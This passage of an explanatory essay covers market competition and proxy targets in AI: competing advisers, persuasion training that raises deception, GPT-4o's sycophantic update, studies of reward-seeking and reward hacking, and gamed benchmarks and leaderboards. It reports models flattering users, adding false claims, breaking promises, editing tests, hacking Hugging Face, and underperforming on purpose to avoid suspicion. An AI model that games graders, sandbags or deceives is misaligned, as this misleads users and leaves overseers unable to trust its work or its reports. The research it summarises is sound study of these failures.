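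The later studies also have weaknesses. People having a heart attack usually go where the ambulance takes them, so competition can only have helped them indirectly, for example if hospitals improved their overall management to attract other patients. Price, choice and information changed at roughly the same time, so the studies can't show which mattered most. American studies of hospitals with fixed prices have mostly found that competition helps, but Gaynor and colleagues cite one from the Los Angeles area that found higher death rates where competition was greater, and another that found no effect.

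Fixed prices can't be enough by themselves, because New York's emissions tests had them too. Fixed prices only direct competition towards whatever the person choosing wants, such as survival for a patient or a certificate for the owner of a polluting car.

### Several misaligned advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition could protect people who use AI systems even if none of the systems shares their goals. In its model, a user has to choose an action without knowing some relevant fact. Several AI providers know more about that fact, but each has its own preferences about what the user does. Each provider first fixes how its system will converse. The user, who knows how each system behaves, consults them all and then chooses.

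In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective favors better treatment, other things being equal, but also favors getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. In a version with invented numbers, an illness has two equally common forms, which the doctor can't tell apart. A red drug works better on form 1 and a blue drug on form 2. Each company's objective is the patient's benefit, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its drug.

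| Illness and drug | Benefit to patient | Value to red company | Value to blue company | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1, red | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Form 1, blue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Form 2, red | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Form 2, blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each company wants every patient to take its own drug, so neither is a trustworthy adviser. But the companies' average is always 0.2 more than the patient's benefit, because their biases cancel out.

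If the doctor could consult only the red company's system, it would reveal nothing, because the red company wants the doctor to prescribe its drug to everyone. An uninformed doctor does so anyway, since the red drug's average benefit is 0.45 and the blue drug's is 0.40. If the blue company's system then enters the market and reveals which form each patient has, the doctor prescribes correctly and the average benefit rises to 0.55. The blue company gains by telling the truth, since its own value rises from 0.45 to 0.75. It could gain even more by reporting some cases of form 1 as form 2, but then the red company would gain by exposing this.

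The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a when the unknown fact is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

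In the example, both weights are ½, c is −0.2 and ε is 0. Collina and colleagues prove that in any *Nash equilibrium*, where no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned provider. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that an aligned provider could lead the user to the best action. Another version drops this assumption and has the user try all the providers, then use only the best one.

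The proof generalises the blue company's decision. Suppose the user did worse than the theorem allows. If any one provider then switched to behaving as an aligned provider would, the user would gain more than 2ε. The providers' weighted average follows the user's value to within ε both before and after the switch, so it would rise too. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

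Consulting several advisers is not enough if they ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. Their interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each acts as if the judge would hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer identifies all the innocent defendants but also describes half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge acquits everyone the lawyer describes as innocent, so a third of all defendants are guilty and go free. This would not have happened if the prosecutor had responded to the lawyer's claims.

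The researchers also tested whether such averages exist. A language model's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios represented the user, and its ratings under 100 reworded versions of its instructions represented the providers. The best weighted average had about half the squared error of the best single version, and about a quarter in a second test, which involved predicting people's average film ratings. An unweighted average did poorly, and in the film test it was worse than the best single version. These results suggest that the condition may be easier to meet than aligning any one model, but the providers were variations on a prompt rather than companies with money at stake.

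The condition fails if the providers are all biased in the same direction. Suppose some patients would be better off with no drug. The companies' average now favours either drug over no drug by 0.2, and no choice of weights can remove this bias. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the doctor could still lose up to 0.2 under the guarantee, twice what honest advice was worth to the doctor in the first example.

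The same problem could arise with Alder and Birch. Their desires to take users from each other cancel out, but if investors reward both for the time people spend with an assistant, both will favour answers that keep people talking. Rivals that compete on the same proxy share a bias, and the mechanism this theorem describes can't correct a shared bias.

Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that the user has to interpret all the advice correctly and that the providers have to find an equilibrium of a very complex game. The model has only one kind of user, and the guarantee covers nobody else. For example, a car owner who consulted several competing garages about how to pass an emissions test might get excellent advice, but the guarantee would not protect the people who breathe the car's exhaust.

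### What separates the two outcomes

The field studies differ in who makes the choice and what that person wants and can judge:

| Market | Who chooses or pays | What they want and can judge | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | A pass | Slightly more lenient tests |
| Corporate credit ratings | Company issuing the debt | A high rating | Higher and less accurate ratings, or no change in their level (disputed) |
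| NHS hospitals, 1990s | Local buyer | Low prices and short waits | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
| NHS hospitals from 2006 | Patient | Good care, with some data on it | Fewer deaths |

Competition is likely to improve what people get when those who choose want the goal itself, can tell whether they are getting it in time to switch, and suffer most of the harm from a bad choice. What they want matters most, because it determines whether the other conditions help. Better information about hospitals helps patients find good care, but publishing every garage's pass rate on emissions tests would mainly help owners of polluting cars find a lenient garage.

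By this test, competition could improve the same AI assistant for some uses but not for others. A programmer who asks it for code can usually run the code to see whether it works, so competition should reward the firm whose assistant writes better code. A student who wants a finished essay may be satisfied with an assistant that teaches them nothing. The student can compare several assistants and switch freely, but this will only push firms to build assistants that write better essays.

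## AI systems trained on customers' choices and graders' scores

When a student switches to a better essay-writing assistant, this puts pressure on the firms that make such assistants, but people at those firms still have to decide what to change. A developer can skip that decision by training the assistant directly on people's choices. The assistant then gives more of the kinds of answers people choose. If they choose flattering answers, it will flatter them more, even if nobody at the firm decided that it should.

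*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that training and the market select AI systems in much the same way. A training program reinforces the attempts that scored well and drops the rest, a customer gives the next job to the system that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a system that breaks a rule. The paper summarizes all of these with the *reward frequency*, which is how often each action earns a reward in each situation. It doesn't show who gave the reward or why. If an automatic scorer checks only that a task was completed, completing it always earns the reward, even when a person would have wanted the system to stop.

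### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience and checked whether they became less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on multipolar traps. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 test items, and El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

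The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and picked a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't check them against a source.

El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two messages and then trains on the one that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what each character thought of the two messages. The researchers then compared each trained model's messages with those of the untrained original. They had GPT-4o flag misleading claims in the sales pitches, and figures that were missing from the source in the other two tasks:

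| Task and model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
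| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged something dangerous or illegal stayed below 2% but increased in all four runs.

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post said 80.

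The "6.3% increase in sales" in the abstract means that the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, 6.3 percentage points more than an even split. Total sales in the experiment could not rise, because every character had to buy one of two products. If both sellers used the trained model, each would on average win half the contests, and customers would read slightly more misleading pitches. Alder and Birch end up in the same position when both send reminders.

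The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures do come from a single run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points and disinformation rose by 188.6%.

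Relative increases can look large when the behaviour is rare. Qwen's 188.6% is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is still substantial. Llama's 14.0% is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate in two of the gradings, so the whole 14.0% comes from the other one.

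The link between winning and dishonesty is also weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Llama's posts got more likes but contained fewer invented figures. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and misalignment in eight of ten cases, but each correlation has at most three data points, because there were only an untrained model and two trained ones to compare.

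El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often in every task. The measures of misalignment rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 with the first audience. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased in every run with both audiences. But with the second audience, the rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and dangerous encouragement fell slightly.

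GPT-4o counted only numbers that were missing from the source as "disinformation", so it would overlook a false claim about a bomber's motive but flag a correct figure that the model being evaluated happened to know. People labelled 20 examples for each measure and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for four measures and on 16 for dangerous encouragement. Whether a candidate's promise to "fight for the people" is a form of misalignment is debatable. El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides people, and that a model that uses it just to win votes is not being truthful.

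The researchers also tested whether real people would prefer the trained model's writing. In an online survey, 38 people compared pairs of pitches for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made up to 25 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than the reported p-value suggests. Participants judged only sales pitches and were not asked whether they had noticed any false claims.

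El and Zou did not train a comparison model on pitches picked at random, so some of the changes may come from the extra training itself. The experiment is good evidence that training on an audience's choices makes a model more persuasive, and that telling the model to stay faithful doesn't reliably keep it honest. It is weaker evidence that the models won because they were dishonest.

The set-up also leaves out the usual way that customers punish false claims. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, but the simulated customers never received anything. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise made-up claims. They also expect AI systems to do more of people's shopping in future, in which case a simulated customer would be a fairly accurate model of the real one.

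### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

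OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. It had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Similarly, Alder's bonus for growth drew its employee away from accuracy work.

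Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said that it would let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches.

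This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons. The diagnosis is still plausible, partly because a trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to detect one that has learned to please them.

### Engagement as a product target

*Engagement* means how much and how often people use a product. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed they found ChatGPT useful. Alder's investors reason the same way about weekly users, and the inference is sound until someone starts optimising for return visits.

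*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (New York Times, November 2025) reported that the sycophantic update had beaten other candidates in a trial partly because people were more likely to return to it each day. The article also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

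Return visits are a risky target because people often seem to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A firm that chose between the models in these experiments by users' willingness to return would therefore have picked the one that did more harm.

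Within days, users were publicly mocking the April update for its flattery, and their complaints helped end it. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people complained about losing the older model that OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. This was GPT-4o without the April update, and people had many reasons to prefer it. Complaints probably limit blatant flattery, but they are less likely to limit a mild version that makes each conversation slightly more pleasant.

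### From a rewarded score to a pursued goal

A model can learn to flatter people without knowing that a thumbs-up button exists, just as labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation became careless without intending to. A more capable model might instead work out that something is scoring it and try to get a high score from it. A model's *grader* is whatever scores it, whether a program, a reward model or a person.

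Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, while *reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it. The boat that circled the same blocks was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider faking a program's test results, guess that the grader would notice, and write the program properly instead. Its work is fine, but it would lose this reason for writing the program properly if it thought nobody would check.

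Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to serve its users and one that tries to score well behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Some models reveal it in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an odd number but gave an even one after noticing data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. It also cites an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and their written reasoning doesn't always match their behaviour.

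### An experiment with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. To instil each belief, they trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that presented it as fact. The documents described what each party rewarded but never how AI systems behaved, so a model could not just copy behaviour from them. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants works badly, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise a test.

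Researchers made two copies of each model. They gave one copy text saying that OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and gave the other copy text saying the reverse. They then had both copies do ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks. If a model used them more often when the grader supposedly preferred them, it was following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers ran the same test with two other harmless coding-style choices, and with users or European Union law in place of OpenAI's leadership.

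Describing only one party's preference had not worked. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes the ambiguity about whose preference the model is following.

The measure is a gap in log-odds. Write R₁ for the rate of a behaviour in the copy that thinks the grader wants it, and R₂ for the rate in the copy that thinks the grader wants the opposite. Then

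gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive gap favours the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate already near 100% can't rise much further. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader. The researchers suspect that this version had not learned its role well, and the original model already favoured the grader. This makes the exact size of a gap hard to interpret, and comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable.

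The main comparison used four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, copies saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

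The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
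|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The other copy changed much more. It mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

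Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned during that training to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shifts were 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents had not mentioned cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few tricks.

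The evidence that reward-seeking increased during training comes from a single run of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The tasks were mostly short, and reading invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after a similar kind of training. It did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the o3 result was a mistake.

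Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, which found that the model internally distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model had apparently been using what it knew about the grader to score well.

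### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains such changes with two factors. Training strengthens a pattern of thinking more when the pattern leads to more rewarded behaviour, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. Reward-seeking is probably rare at first, but it can be useful in almost any task.

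An invented example shows how the second fact could outweigh the first. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, such as rereading a proof, with a weight of 1. It also has a general habit of predicting what the grader wants, with a weight of 1/1,000. Both work equally well, and each round of training doubles the weight of every habit that helped. After 20 rounds on a single kind of task, the general habit is still 1,000 times weaker, because both weights have doubled 20 times. If the 20 rounds are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each specific habit doubles only twice, to 4, while the general habit doubles 20 times, to about 1,049. The general habit then has about 260 times the weight of each specific habit.

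*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could then remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. Such measurements would also help test arguments like the one above, most of which have so far been qualitative.

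But sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general habit that helps with nearly every task, and it starts out much more common than reward-seeking in a model that has already learned to follow instructions. In the example above, both habits would grow at the same rate as long as the grader rewarded what users wanted. Reward-seeking grows faster only in tasks where the two differ, such as when a program can pass its tests without working. Flaws in graders may therefore matter more than how varied the training is.

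In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that exploiting the grader then counts as following instructions, so a model that sincerely follows instructions earns nearly as much reward as one that seeks reward. According to the essay, it is far from certain that training will produce models that aim mainly at reward or something similar.

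### The case that training has mostly gone well

Some researchers are more optimistic about the same years of training. Most models have become better at doing what their developers intend, even though developers have enormously increased the pressure to score well. The classic worry was that optimising hard for flawed scores would instead produce AI systems that pursued things people don't value. On the optimistic view, models learn what people consider good from the text used at the start of training, and later training needs only to steer them towards it. Models do sometimes cheat on coding tasks, but less than the theory behind that worry would suggest, and they often admit it when asked. In some well-known examples of deception, a manager in the scenario seemed to be hinting that the model should break the rules, and the behaviour nearly disappeared when the model was clearly told not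 to.

OpenAI's own experiments offer some support. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model but got much weaker results on two others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

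These results show that strong training pressure can spread good behaviour as well as bad, depending on what the training rewards. They are weaker evidence about why the models behave well. A reward-seeking model would also do better on an honesty test if it recognised the test, and the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed honesty would score well.

Clear instructions have not always stopped models from cheating either. In Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on about 35% of coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, even when the prompt asked it to say that the task was impossible. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Newer models have therefore not consistently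 cheated less than older ones.

Meinke, who supervised the Apollo Research experiment, goes further and thinks models from different developers now tend to become reward-seekers. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to get a high score. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, so he concludes that it generalised from a learned tendency to pursue high scores. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that all models become reward-seekers, but Olmo 3 probably went through much less of this training than the leading commercial models.

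The optimists are probably right that most models behave well most of the time, and that little in the evidence suggests a hidden long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* accepts much of this. It argues that a model that wants a good score on its present task is considerably safer than one that is scheming for power. Its wishes are usually cheap to satisfy, it has little reason to help other copies of itself, and its cheating is often easy to notice. (The essay still expects such models to become dangerous if they get far more capable than people.)

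Redwood Research also describes a nearer problem, in which a model's work looks good wherever someone is likely to check it and is poor elsewhere. Developers can measure fairly quickly whether a change makes a model more capable, but they often can't tell whether a piece of safety research is right. A reward-seeking model might therefore speed up capabilities work more than safety research, while its reports on both looked equally convincing.

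## Benchmark scores and leaderboards as targets

Developers usually test whether a change has made a model more capable by running the model on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, for years the best-known benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share a model gets right. People care about the score because they expect a model that does well on this sample of questions to do well on others, including their own.

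Most customers don't have time to compare a dozen models on their own work, so they look at published scores, as do investors and journalists. Developers put their best scores in launch announcements. The race for first place can be very close. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, doubt that one developer could take first place twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

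### How a score can rise without the ability

Suppose Alder's assistant can solve 60% of problems like those in a benchmark, but has memorised the answers to half of the benchmark's questions because they were in its training data. It scores 100% on that half and 60% on the rest, or 80% overall. This can happen without anyone at Alder intending it, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss test questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, measured the effect by writing new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

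A model can also learn the format of a test. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to MMLU, such as reordering the answer options, could shift a model's ranking by up to eight places. Practice with four-option questions may raise a model's score, but users rarely ask questions in that format.

Developers also choose what to report. A firm that runs 20 benchmarks can announce the eight on which its model leads, or give its own model more attempts per question than it gives a rival's.

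Reward hacking can raise benchmark scores too. For example, a model asked to make code run faster could tamper with the timer instead. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that some AI agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, had looked up the later fix in the project's history. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning exposed many cases of cheating. An evaluator that checks only the final score would count such cases as successes.

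Some benchmarks are poor measures before anyone optimises for them. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI graded four benchmarks in October 2026 and found one sound and three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on another four because too little information about them had been published.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena was meant to avoid leaked questions by letting its users write their own. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model i a strength πᵢ so that its chance of beating model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). It reports these strengths on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

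Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version of Alder's assistant has a true score of 1,200, and that a limited number of votes gives each measured score a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. This is roughly the error on the researchers' own entries. One score will be right on average, but the highest of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high:

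| Versions tested | Expected highest error, in standard deviations | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

This is regressional failure, and fresh votes on the chosen version would correct it. The inflation is equivalent to only a small gain in quality, since a model that was really 15 points better would win only 52% of its contests. But 15 points can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

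In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. (Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Luck alone would add about 19 points with the errors assumed above, so most of the 50 probably comes from real differences between the simulated versions. A developer who chooses among versions that really differ ends up with one that Arena's voters prefer, though it is less certain that other people would prefer it too.

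In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and had not released it. The released version ranked 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives developers data, because they see the prompts users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. The prompts are useful because some recur. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

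To measure what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much Arena data they used:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

GPT-4o judged the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The paper's abstract reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a "112%" gain. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. This is only partly convincing, because MMLU tests knowledge in a multiple-choice format, and practice in answering users' questions could make a model more useful without adding to its knowledge.

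LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said the study contained errors. It said that any developer could submit as many models as they liked, that it had publicly described pre-release testing since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It also said that open models accounted for about 40% of the data. Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6% if models with downloadable weights (29.7%) are counted together with fully open-source ones (8.9%), so that dispute is largely about what counts as open.

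The reply about equal access is weaker. If every developer tested 27 versions, the ranking might be fairer, but every published score would still be too high, and all the developers would do more testing for roughly the same places. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed the site was showing its models too rarely. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's tone, but it doesn't affect the statistical point.

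*Why machines will still not rule the world (2026)* concludes from the study that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since people also vote for answers that are correct or clear. It is more plausible for questions whose answers voters can't check.

### What a benchmark can show

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmarks are highly unsuitable for measuring general cognitive ability, partly because developers optimise for them and partly because few people have checked whether high scores predict success at real work. He also argues that models often lack a robust grasp of tasks on which they score well, citing experiments that changed a problem in ways that shouldn't matter and studies of models' internal workings.

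Rewording a problem is a good test of understanding. In 2024, Apple researchers found that changing the numbers in school arithmetic problems lowered models' scores, and that adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much further. If a model could do the arithmetic, neither change should have mattered much.

Fodor's point about inference has held up better than his evidence. A rising score doesn't by itself establish a general ability in any model, old or new. But his evidence that models lacked robust abilities came from systems available by early 2025, so later systems need new tests.

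A benchmark score has limits even when no one has gamed it. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 5% would matter far more than going from 90% to 95%. A straight line on a chart of scores therefore doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily.

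### Inflated scores and real progress

Suppose the previous version of Alder's assistant could solve 40% of the benchmark's problems and had memorised none of them. The new version can solve 60% but scores 80% because half the questions leaked and it memorised the answers. The score has risen by 40 points and the ability by 20, so the new score is inflated, but the assistant has still improved.

METR has some of the best evidence that progress is real. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the set was running out of tasks that were hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of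 about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR then added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on the older set in March 2025. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. People attempted many of the new tasks for comparison, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks. Because the tasks are new, memorising old test questions can't easily explain these results.

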